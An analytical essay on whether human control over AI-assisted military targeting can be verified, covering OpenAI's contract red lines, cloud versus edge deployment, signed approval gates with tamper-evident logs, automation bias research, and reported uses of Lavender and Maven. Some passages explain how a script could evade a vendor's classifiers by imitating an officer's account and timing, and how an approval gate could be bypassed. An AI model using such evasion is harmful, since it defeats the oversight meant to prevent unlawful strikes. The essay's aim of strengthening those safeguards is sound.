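Someone might reject premise 1 by reading Altman's principle to require only that the military has named a responsible human. The software still couldn't tell whether this was true, because the model doesn't receive the letter appointing the sleeping lieutenant. Under OpenAI's contract, the software would also need information about whether law or policy requires human control of the weapon, and that can depend on an approval that senior officials never made public.

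Premise 2 is easier to attack, because a deployed model usually receives much more than the question. If it works as an agent, it gets a list of the tools it can call, and a tool named "release weapon" would be a strong hint. Its standing instructions may describe the workflow. The company that runs the service also has metadata, such as the account, the unit, and the time and number of requests. If a new table arrives every four seconds all night, and no request ever asks why number 7 ranks above number 3, the requests probably come from a program rather than an officer.

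Arms control researchers look for similar signs on the battlefield. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) mentions reactions that seem too fast for a human, and swarms that split into more independent groups than a realistic number of operators could control.

Suppose 1,000 requests have identical text, and an officer reviews the ranking for 950 of them. A rule that uses only the text makes the fewest errors by allowing all 1,000, which lets 50 unreviewed rankings through. In general, if a share *q* of identical requests leads to a proper review, any rule that uses only the text will be wrong in at least a share min(*q*, 1 − *q*) of cases. A better classifier can reduce false alarms, but it can't bring the error rate below this limit.

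Suppose the metadata makes 60 of the requests look suspicious, and 40 of those would go unreviewed. If the company blocks all 60, the errors fall from 50 to 30. Ten unreviewed rankings still get through, and 20 officers who would have reviewed theirs get no ranking.

Those ten may well be the cases that somebody disguised. The customer's own software produces much of the metadata, so a script can pass for an officer by using her account and waiting 90 seconds between requests. A line in the request promising that an officer will review the list doesn't prove that one will. Tool names can mislead too. A call to a tool named "save ranking", which writes to a database, doesn't identify the program that reads the database next. A legitimate workflow can also look suspicious if a program requests a fresh ranking every minute so that the officer always has the latest one on her screen.

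Context therefore works best for detecting breaches that people aren't trying to hide. That may include many breaches, since a squadron that skips steps under pressure probably won't bother to disguise it. But OpenAI claims more, writing that its deployment architecture will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", partly by running and updating classifiers.

Transformer relays a report in The Verge that cites a source with knowledge of the companies' negotiations with the Pentagon. The source said that classifiers couldn't confirm whether a human had reviewed a decision to attack. The source is anonymous, but the case of the two headquarters supports the same point without inside knowledge. The source also said that OpenAI's classifiers wouldn't be allowed to block an action that the government considered legal. Whether that is true depends on the unpublished contract,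 and it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim to full discretion over its safeguards.

Arms inspectors once had to distinguish two missiles that looked the same from the outside, the SS-20 and the SS-25, because a treaty banned only the SS-20. They used equipment that measured neutrons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives this example and says that AI systems lack a comparable way to detect harmful outcomes before they happen.

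Studying photographs of the missiles more carefully wouldn't have helped, because the difference didn't show on the outside. Similarly, the evidence that distinguishes the two headquarters is at the officer's console and at the weapon, so somebody has to collect it there.

### Whether a cloud model can power an autonomous weapon

OpenAI also argues that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons, because it supplies the models only through the cloud and such weapons "would require edge deployment", meaning a model on the weapon itself. If that is right, OpenAI can keep its models out of these weapons without software that can tell whether a human is responsible.

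Delay is a good reason to take this seriously. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to reach a data center through a geostationary satellite, and the answer takes another quarter of a second to return. If the model needs five seconds to write its answer, a missile approaching a ship at just under the speed of sound will be about a mile closer when the answer arrives. Altmann thinks faster reaction is probably the strongest military motive for autonomous weapons, because against an equally capable enemy, a delay of even a few seconds can mean losing the target or one's own systems. A weapon that had to wait for an answer from a data center would lose much of that advantage.

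The other reason is that a weapon can lose its link to the cloud. An enemy can jam the radio or destroy a relay, and mountains can block the signal. A weapon that depends on a cloud model for every decision can't make any without that link. An army preparing to fight a capable enemy would want weapons that keep working when the link is lost, and OpenAI isn't supplying a model for such weapons under this agreement.

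However, many weapons already depend on a link. Around 40 countries have armed drones, according to Altmann, and human operators fly them remotely and choose targets from video. A link that is good enough for a human operator will often be good enough for a model that replaces the operator. Jamming would cut the drone off from its model, just as it cuts today's drones off from their operators. Until then, the drone would be selecting and engaging targets without a human, and the definition in Directive 3000.09 doesn't mention where the software runs.

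The munitions may not need a link during the attack. In the headquarters with the script, the cloud model finished its work before launch, and the munitions needed only enough software to fly to a position and recognize a vehicle. A truck going 40 miles an hour moves only about 100 yards in the five and a half seconds that would be fatal to the ship, and an onboard camera can correct for that.

Transformer reports that Anthropic rejects OpenAI's reasoning, and quotes The Atlantic's description of the boundary between cloud and edge as "less a wall and more of a gradient". Drones can work in mesh networks, where machines relay data to one another, and those networks can include data centers. Drones like those already used in Ukraine often run a small vision model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer. The model classifies something as a target or not in a split second, while the rest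 of the processing happens in the cloud.

| Arrangement | What the cloud model does | Link during the attack | Does cloud-only supply prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model on board the weapon | Nothing | Unnecessary | Yes |
| Targets chosen before launch | Ranks the vehicles | Unnecessary | No |
| Targets sent to drones in flight | Chooses targets, while a small onboard model guides the final approach | Occasional | No |
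| Model in the remote operator's place | Nearly everything | Constant | No, but it would be slow and easy to jam |

OpenAI's argument is sound if a "fully autonomous" weapon is one that uses an onboard language model to choose targets after launch, with no outside help. But that definition leaves out three of the four arrangements in the table, and OpenAI's red line against directing autonomous weapons has no exception for directing them from a data center.

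The promise also covers only the models OpenAI supplies under this agreement, not its downloadable models, such as the one EdgeRunner AI adapted for soldiers.

Cloud deployment is more useful for letting OpenAI monitor requests and stop answering them. OpenAI bases its confidence on the combination of cloud deployment, its classifiers, its contract and cleared staff, but that argument again depends on what the company can learn from the requests.

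### An approval step from request to release

Engineers can also put safeguards around the model, the simplest of which is to restrict its tools. If the model can write only to an officer's screen, it can't load a munition, whatever it outputs. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) makes this a design rule, under which models produce structured outputs but never executable commands.

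*ARC* (2026), a proposed set of rules for robots, ties each authorization to one robot, one class of task and one site. Under a scheme like that, permission to use a munition in the desert wouldn't cover using the same munition in a town.

Restricted tools wouldn't have stopped the script, because it copied the positions out of an ordinary ranking. To stop it, the launcher's own software has to reject any target that an authorized officer hasn't approved. For vehicle number 3, one of the three that the careful officer accepted, such an approval step might work like this:

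1. The officer's program requests the ranking. The service records the request, the account, the time and the version of the model, and then the ranking itself.
2. The officer's console displays the ranking and the footage, and records what was on the screen and when.
3. She approves number 3 with a smart card and a PIN. The card adds a digital signature, a code that only its secret key can produce, to a message containing the vehicle's position, the type of weapon and an expiry time ten minutes away.
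4. A program in the launcher, the gate, looks up the officer's public key in a registry and uses it to check the signature. It also checks that she may approve this kind of strike and that the approval hasn't expired, and records the result.
5. The launcher releases the munition and records the time.
6. The system seals all these records so that nobody can change them later without leaving a trace.

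*Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes the registry lookup in step 4 as part of a chain of records that includes both software actions and human approvals. Each record in the six steps proves something fairly specific:

| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Request and ranking | What the model received and produced | Where the ranking went next |
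| Console recording | What the officer had in front of her | Whether she looked at it or understood it |
| Signature | Somebody with her card and PIN approved number 3 | Whether it was her, and how carefully she decided |
| Gate's decision | The approval met the rules loaded at the time | Whether the rules were right, and whether anything launched |
| Release record | A munition launched at that time | Whether anyone approved it |
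| Sealed log | Nobody has changed the records since the sealing | Whether the records were accurate in the first place |

An inquiry would need to match the gate's decisions with the release records, because neither is enough alone. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling software agents, explains that an execution log can show that something happened, but only a record of the decision can establish whether it was authorized and under which policy. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) points out that evidence of authorization isn't evidence of execution either. If 40 munitions are missing from the squadron's store and the gate has recorded only 38 approvals, then either two launches bypassed the gate or two munitions were lost.

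The sealing uses a hash, a short code that a program computes from a record. Changing a single character of the record changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the code. To link the records in a chain, the program computes each code from the current record and the previous code:

*L*ᵢ = *H*(*L*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

Here *H* is the hash function, *r*ᵢ is the *i*th record, and *L*ᵢ is its code. If somebody alters the fifth approval after the strike, its code and every later code will no longer match.

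An attacker could still delete the whole log or build a new chain from false records. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots that run on language models, therefore regularly signs the latest code or deposits it with a separate trusted service. If the squadron did this once an hour, an attacker could erase up to an hour of approvals without being detected immediately. *AuthGuard-R* suggests that high-risk systems might do it after every privileged action, which would presumably include every strike.

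The gate distinguishes the two headquarters because the script can't produce a signature, so the gate rejects its list. Somebody could get around this by giving the script an officer's card and PIN. Premise 3 would then apply again, because the signature would be identical whether the officer or the script had used the card. But this would take more deliberate wrongdoing than connecting two programs, which was all it took without the gate. An officer would have to lend out her authority to kill, and her name would be on every approval.

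### Checking the records from outside

An outside auditor could check that the squadron uses the gate, but the recordings would be full of military secrets. Altmann explained in 2024 that *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) had proposed verifying compliance with a treaty by checking after an attack whether a human had controlled it. He argues that checking beforehand is nearly hopeless because the same drone can attack under human or computer control. Armies would consider a software inspection too intrusive, and they could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left.

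In Altmann's scheme, the control station and the weapon each record the attack in a "black box" that the army keeps. The station's recording includes the information shown to the operator, the commands she received and gave, and a video of her hands on the controls. It also identifies her and the accountable commander. The system computes a hash of each recording and stores the hash and the time in a "glass box", which inspectors can read.

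Immediately after the attack, the station also sends its code to the weapon. If inspectors later find the code in the weapon's glass box, they have evidence that the two had a working link, and the station's time stamp must be the earlier one. (A weapon that destroys itself when it attacks would have to send its data to the station beforehand.)

Months later, when the recordings no longer matter to the fighting, the inspectors choose some attacks, either at random or because something looked suspicious. The army hands over the recordings of those attacks, and the inspectors compute the hashes again. If they match the original hashes, nobody has changed the recordings since the attack.

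This could work for a contract as well as for a treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the codes before any treaty exists. An auditor acceptable to both OpenAI and the Pentagon could also hold them without learning anything secret. The auditor would still need the original recordings to check an attack, so the Pentagon would have to agree in advance to hand them over.

The scheme can't detect a staged video, because the video's hash would still be valid. Altmann writes that cheating and countermeasures still need systematic study. The scheme also requires an operator and a working link for every attack, so it can't certify a loitering munition that chooses its own target after launch.

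Investigators can also gather some evidence without the army's help. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, recommends examining drone wreckage, because lethal autonomy might be "just a setting" on a weapon that humans otherwise control remotely. If a drone had no way to receive commands, that is strong evidence that it acted autonomously. Kallenborn admits that sophisticated military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data.

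He also says that the absence of a specialized AI chip would be strong evidence that a drone lacked autonomous capabilities. That seems doubtful when the model can run somewhere other than the drone. The second headquarters' munitions could have carried cheap processors, since a data center chose their targets. Their wreckage would look the same whether or not an officer had spent an hour on the target list.

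### Who holds the keys

Someone has to issue the officers' cards, write the gate's rules and keep the logs. If OpenAI ran the gate, its service could withhold the positions until it received a valid signature. The squadron couldn't switch the gate off, and the logs would be outside the chain of command. But OpenAI would need to know which officers may approve which strikes, and a fault in its data center could stop a lawful attack.

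A company that controlled the release of every target would have something much like the veto that the Pentagon refused to give Anthropic. According to Transformer, Altman told his staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and it would be difficult to control every release without making some. A company can also weaken its safeguards when the customer asks, as Google's contract allows.

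Wei and Shu want the state to control almost everything except the model. The state would decide which outputs can inform which actions, how tasks move between models, when a new version comes into use, what the system refuses, what it logs and who gives final approval. Commercial models would be replaceable parts behind this layer of state control. They treat a supplier's refusals, updates and power to withdraw as threats to a state's control of its own decisions, even when the supplier means no harm. They point out that a human can be nominally in the loop while an outside supplier effectively determines her options.

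They make a good case for state control of approvals, since the military knows who has authority over which weapon and has to answer for the strike. Their case for state control of refusals and logs is weaker. If the state controls both, the squadron's superiors can remove a rule and then decide who finds out. The auditors' findings on responsible AI give little reason to think the Pentagon would police itself well. Officials told the auditors that more access to people who know the department's guidelines would help, according to KJZZ.

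No single party has to hold all the keys. The military could issue the cards and run the gate, an outside auditor could hold the keys that seal the records, and OpenAI could still decide what its model refuses. A commander under fire would never have to wait for a company's approval, and a squadron couldn't secretly rewrite its records. *Mandato* (2026) describes a log for software agents that lets an auditor check its completeness and integrity without trusting the operator.

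OpenAI would also need a right to see the auditor's findings, and the public terms of its agreement don't include one. Information tends to go from vendors to the Pentagon instead. For example, the Pentagon's October guidance on "unbiased" AI lets its buyers ask vendors about safeguards, content moderation and other controls on a model's outputs, according to MeriTalk.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that divides the power to authorize force among officers. It records an accountable officer for each military system and turns the rules of engagement and the mission plan into clauses that software can apply. For certain kinds of attack, the system may use force only if several designated officers each allow it through a separate "interlock", so one compromised component can't authorize a strike. The clauses can run on a chip inside the weapon,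 and the weapon's authority to use force ends at the limits of area and time that the commander set, even if it has lost its communications link.

However, an interlock is software that applies clauses people approved earlier, and it prompts an officer only when those clauses require it. All the interlocks could therefore allow a strike while every officer was asleep. That may be acceptable for the ship's gun, where the captain has to judge in advance, but it doesn't provide the kind of review that caught the crane truck.

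*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers whether AI chips in drones could prove to another country what kind of decisions they make. It acknowledges that if the chips only verify, a country could stop the verification and break its commitments at any moment. It also argues that guarantees in the hardware could help a country protect civilian control of its own armed forces, because if a military consists largely of AI systems, whoever controls those systems controls the country.

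| Proposal | Who would hold control | How far it has come |
|---|---|---|
| Altmann's sealed recordings | The army keeps the recordings and a treaty body keeps the codes | A design that, he says, still needs development and testing |
| Wei and Shu's state-owned layers | The state | A concept, with no experiments |
| Blycha and colleagues' interlocks | Designated officers, with an independent registry | A design with a fictional search-and-rescue exercise; they leave lethal weapons to a later paper |
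| *AuthGuard-R*'s gate and log | Whoever runs the robot | An evaluation that includes the delay and storage the log requires |
| *Cryptographically verifiable authorization*'s proofs | Whoever sets the policy | A proof of concept |
| Guarantees in drone chips | The countries in an agreement | Speculation about extending a design for data centers |

The individual parts are more ordinary than they look in the table. Altmann writes that armed forces already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks, that the necessary software is widely used, and that the extra cost would be negligible. He thinks the main obstacle is a lack of political will.

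He may be underestimating how hard it would be to put a gate in the path of every launch. Suppose jamming cuts the launcher off from the registry of officers while enemy vehicles approach. If the gate stays shut, troops may die because of a failed lookup. If it opens by default, a squadron could avoid the check by unplugging a cable. Wei and Shu note that a system that always shuts down may be safer, but is still brittle without a fallback. One fallback would be to load a short list of authorized officers into the launcher before each mission, set to expire after a day. The gate could then check a signature without a link, but an officer who lost her authority after the list was loaded could still approve strikes until it expired.

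## Whether approving a machine's recommendation is enough

Suppose the launcher's gate works, and an officer has used her own card to approve vehicle 7, the crane truck beside the clinic. The log now contains a genuine human approval of a terrible target. Did she make a decision, or did she only sign off on the machine's ranking?

To decide, she needed time to open the footage. She also needed information from outside the model's ranked table, because the table listed number 7 as a launcher and nothing in it would show her otherwise. She had to be competent to disagree, which meant recognizing a crane and knowing that the model can mistake one for a launcher. And she had to be free to refuse. If her commander wanted 300 targets by dawn, and she had to explain every rejection but no approval, she would probably approve nearly everything.

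None of these conditions makes up for another. An extra hour doesn't help an officer who has only the table, and four seconds is too little time to use even the best footage. Even an officer with plenty of time and good footage may simply accept the machine's recommendation, and psychologists have studied how often people do.

### Trusting machines too much, and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies, for example by accepting its advice despite contrary evidence. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that the machine is reliable.

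People have died both when crews relied on a machine's identification of a target and when they overrode it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which the automated systems of Patriot missile batteries misidentified aircraft and three people died. The crews' established practice was to default to the automatic settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) discusses the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Kahn and her colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as an airliner, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

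### Nine thousand people and some airplanes

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to identify whether an airplane belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants did this by comparing the shape of its wings and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds, they had ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to answer and parts of the plane hidden. After they answered, a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, recommended an answer, and they could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. In one of the nine conditions, there was no advice.

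People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance that they would change was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that more knowledge makes them careful.

That conclusion goes a bit further than the numbers support. The curve measures how much people relied on the AI, but it can't show whether they relied on it too much, because changing an answer isn't a mistake if the advice is right. A smaller analysis provides better evidence. Among participants who did poorly in practice, changes for the better rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their knowledge of AI increased.

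### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy took the same test. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covered only the easier rounds, where anyone could check the AI's advice against the guide.

Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the civilians in 9.0%, but those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. In the rounds where it was wrong, the adjusted estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The cadets did much better than other people their age, but in those rounds they still abandoned their own answer for the AI's wrong one about one time in 12, even though the screen showed evidence against it.

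The study also reports that both groups "rejected" correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make distrust a far bigger problem than trust, but this figure is probably much too high. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 of these rounds should have included it. The analysis has 516, so it seems to count nearly all of them, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right from the start, heard the AI agree and kept her answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer. Some cadets probably did trust the AI too little, but we can't tell how many from the 45% figure.

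Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, even though it was wrong as often as the other adviser. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it is generally sensible to listen more to a tested system. But the same description could also mislead an officer in the field if her software had passed extensive tests in conditions quite unlike hers.

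Real targeting differs from the experiment in ways that mostly make the officer's job harder:

- Participants committed themselves to an answer before they saw the advice. An officer with a ranked list sees the machine's answer first, so she has no judgment of her own to defend.
- Half the advice was wrong, which would keep anyone alert. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids of varying accuracy.
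- The adviser gave a bare answer. A language model can add two fluent sentences of reasons, and Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.
- Nobody could make an error of omission, because the researchers never tested what people do when a machine stays silent about a problem.

The first of these problems is the easiest to fix. Software could show the officer the footage and prompt her to describe what she sees before it displays the ranking. This would take longer, and armies buy these systems largely to save time.

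### Lavender and the 20 seconds

The best-known account of a hurried review comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, reported that the Israeli military used a system called Lavender to give almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled a militant. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the report, the list of potential targets reached 37,000 people at one point, and intelligence officers spent just seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, even though they knew the system was only 90% accurate.

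The well-known figure of 20 seconds per target seems to have started with one officer. According to The Washington Times (2024), the reporting relied on six unnamed intelligence officers, one of whom said they would personally spend about 20 seconds on each target and described the human role as a "rubber stamp". +972 Magazine's later article *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* applies the figure to officers in general.

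The Israeli army disputed the account. In a response quoted by The Conversation, it said analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target is lawful. It also described the software as a tool for managing intelligence, according to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*. Kahn and colleagues partly agree with the army. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they write that early reports of reviews lasting seconds were likely incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted.

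It's hard for an outsider to settle this, and Fortune couldn't verify the officers' accounts. But the army's reply states what analysts must do, and some may not have done it. The accounts of six people with firsthand experience are decent evidence that at least some reviews were very short. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour shifts. If the 90% accuracy applied to the whole list, 3,700 of those names would be mistakes. Confirming that a target was male could catch the system confusing a man with his wife, but not a male civilian with a fighter.

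Automation bias, or trusting the machine too much, explains only part of the haste, because these officers reportedly knew how often the machine was wrong. RUSI thinks the haste probably came from a mixture of bias, fatigue and pressure to approve large numbers of targets. The accounts differ on how long people looked at the recommendations, but both are consistent with commanders having decided how many mistakes they could accept. Training officers to be more skeptical wouldn't change such a decision.

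### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

The American counterpart is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which included Claude when the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) cites sources familiar with the operations who told CNN that Claude and similar tools had flagged potential targets for commanders.

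The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The similar totals don't show that US forces bombed whatever Claude suggested, because the two lists of targets may have differed.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the Iran campaign as head of US Central Command, said that "humans will always make final decisions" on what to shoot and when, and that AI had cut work that used to take hours or days to seconds (Democracy Now!, *Speeding Up the “Kill Chain”*). He was describing the time needed to process data, not the time officers took to review a target. Batt (2026), in *The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic’s Fight*, claims that officers rubber-stamped the recommendations in seconds. She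 is a lawyer arguing a case, and unlike the reports on Lavender, her article includes no officer's account of how long the reviews in Iran took.

### How many minutes per target

Without a stopwatch, one can still work out how much time reviewers could have had. If *n* reviewers each spend *m* minutes of a shift on nothing but reviewing, and *T* targets need approval, then the average time per target is

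*t* = *nm* / *T*.

For Iran, *T* was about 1,000 on the first day, but the number of reviewers isn't public. This illustration assumes 20 reviewers, each working a 12-hour shift, or 720 minutes. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps ran its targeting on Maven with 20 people before the war. Kahn and colleagues report that this matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that needed a staff of over 2,000.

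| Reviewers (illustration) | Targets | Minutes per target |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 14.4 |
| 20, if two people must check each target | 1,000 | 7.2 |
| 84 | 1,000 | About 60 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,440 |

Fourteen minutes is much better than 20 seconds, and might be enough to compare a few satellite images, though not to investigate a doubtful site. Reviewers also take breaks and do other work, so the true figure for 20 people would be lower. But buildings don't move, so staff could have reviewed many of these targets months before the war. For those targets, the first day's total would make the review look more rushed than it was.

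An average also doesn't show how people divide their time. If half the targets are obvious and take two minutes each, the other half can have almost 27 minutes each. This is sensible as long as the targets that look obvious really are. But a compound that the official database lists as an enemy base would look obvious even if the database were wrong.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Amodei said he didn't know whether Claude had played a part in this strike. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

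There is strong evidence that the missile was American. The day after President Trump blamed Iran, the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school, and the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks, as ProPublica reported. Satellite images show that the school and a neighboring Revolutionary Guard base were one compound in 2013, but that by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance.

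How the school became a target is less certain, because the Pentagon hasn't released its investigation. Officials described the findings to Bloomberg, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* relays their account. They said an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which went on listing the site as a military facility. They also said the order for an overwhelming first assault had shortened the time for checking targets, and that some Central Command staff had relied on Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame.

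CNN's sources also said that the targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of them gave "expediency" as the reason and said it contributed directly to the strike on the school. US officials neither confirmed nor denied this.

The claim that an AI chose the school by itself is speculation, and the New Indian Express notes that the available reporting doesn't establish it. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) also treats the claim that Claude put the school on the list as speculation, and relays a different explanation from the technology scholar Kevin Baker. He blames the people who didn't update the database, and the others who "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal".

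Baker seems right about where the error came from, and later accounts of the investigation support him. But the wrong entry had been in the database for years without causing any deaths. Whoever approves a recommendation is supposed to catch errors like this, so the database can't be the whole explanation.

According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reviewers who didn't compare current satellite pictures with older ones would have had little reason to doubt the target. Those reviewers would have lacked independent information, and more time would have helped only if they had used it to look for some. If CNN's sources are right, the people who approved the strike did have a reason to doubt the target but went ahead because they were in a hurry. Both accounts could be true of different people in the same chain, since a warning that a commander dismissed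 may never have reached the reviewers below.

The reliance on Maven looks like an error of omission. Staff apparently took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the intelligence was sound, though Palantir says the software was never meant to check it. Asking whether humans or AI were at fault at Minab is therefore unhelpful, because misunderstanding what a machine checks is a human mistake that people can make only when they have the machine.

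Under Altman's principle, somebody should answer for this strike. Humans were in charge of every decision, but none publicly answered for one. More than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released its findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school. According to Hindustan Times, a UN fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, but the mission's report isn't binding.

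### The hearing of 16 September

Members of Congress had been asking since the spring whether AI was partly at fault. Hegseth answered the Senate Armed Services Committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Lyngaas points out that the law makes commanders responsible for their targeting decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the kill chain they can use AI.

On 16 September the House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission considered whether human decisions of this kind are enough. The official hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists decision-support systems as well as autonomous targeting among the subjects, and mentions the "erosion of meaningful human control" over decisions about life and death. According to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), witnesses told the commission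 that human approval may not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

Hegseth and the witnesses could both be right. A human may have approved every strike in Iran, and many of those approvals may have provided very little oversight. To find out, the commission would have needed to know how many people reviewed the targets, how long they took and how often they rejected one. The five listed witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, an institute for innovative governance and a university ethics center. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, which might have those figures.

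### Whether the machine can make the review better

The military replies that machines help people decide well. Cooper said the AI tools let leaders "cut through the noise and make smarter decisions". Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the work used to be spread over eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand. Copying coordinates between windows takes no moral judgment, so software that does it could leave people more time to study the footage. RUSI, though critical of Israel's practice, agrees that machine learning could in theory help analysts reach much more accurate decisions.

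Minab gives this argument some support. A program that compared satellite images from different years, or searched every database for notes about a site, might well have found the school. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Palantir has since built tools to re-review intelligence and flag inconsistencies, and that Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. These seem like good uses of AI, but reviewers may trust the new checks as they apparently trusted Maven, though with somewhat better reason, and look even less closely themselves.

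The time saved also has to go into reviewing each target. If Maven doubles the hours that a staff can spend checking targets, and the commander responds by asking for ten times as many, the time for each target falls by 80%. In Iran, the order for an overwhelming assault created pressure to strike more targets with less time to check each one.

So did cuts to the staff responsible for preventing civilian deaths. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that the administration had eliminated around 90% of the Pentagon's civilian-harm mission, and that Central Command's team went from ten people to one before it got a handful back. These people could have supplied information that didn't come from the targeting database. Lawfare argues that the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and needs the institutional commitment to do so, which is hard to reconcile with dismissing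 most of the people who do that work.

Fewer civilian deaths per strike would support the military's claim, if investigators outside the units that approved the strikes counted the deaths and the comparison were between similar places and types of target. Records of review times would show whether the saved hours went into judgment. Rejection rates are harder to interpret, because a reviewer who rejects almost nothing may have an excellent list or may not be checking it.

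To tell these apart, testers could plant known errors in the list during realistic exercises, much as airports test baggage screeners with fake images of weapons. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 50 planted errors, such as a school that an old record describes as a barracks. Officers who followed wrong advice as often as the West Point cadets would approve about four of them, while officers who signed everything would approve all 50. The testers would also have to count the genuine targets that officers wrongly rejected, because an officer who rejected every target would catch all the planted errors.

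The same lists could go to officers without the software and to the software alone. If officers with the software did better than officers without it, that would support the military's claim. If officers with the software did no better than the software alone, their approval would add a name to the log without making the people in the school any safer. The Pentagon could keep the targets secret and publish only the rates.
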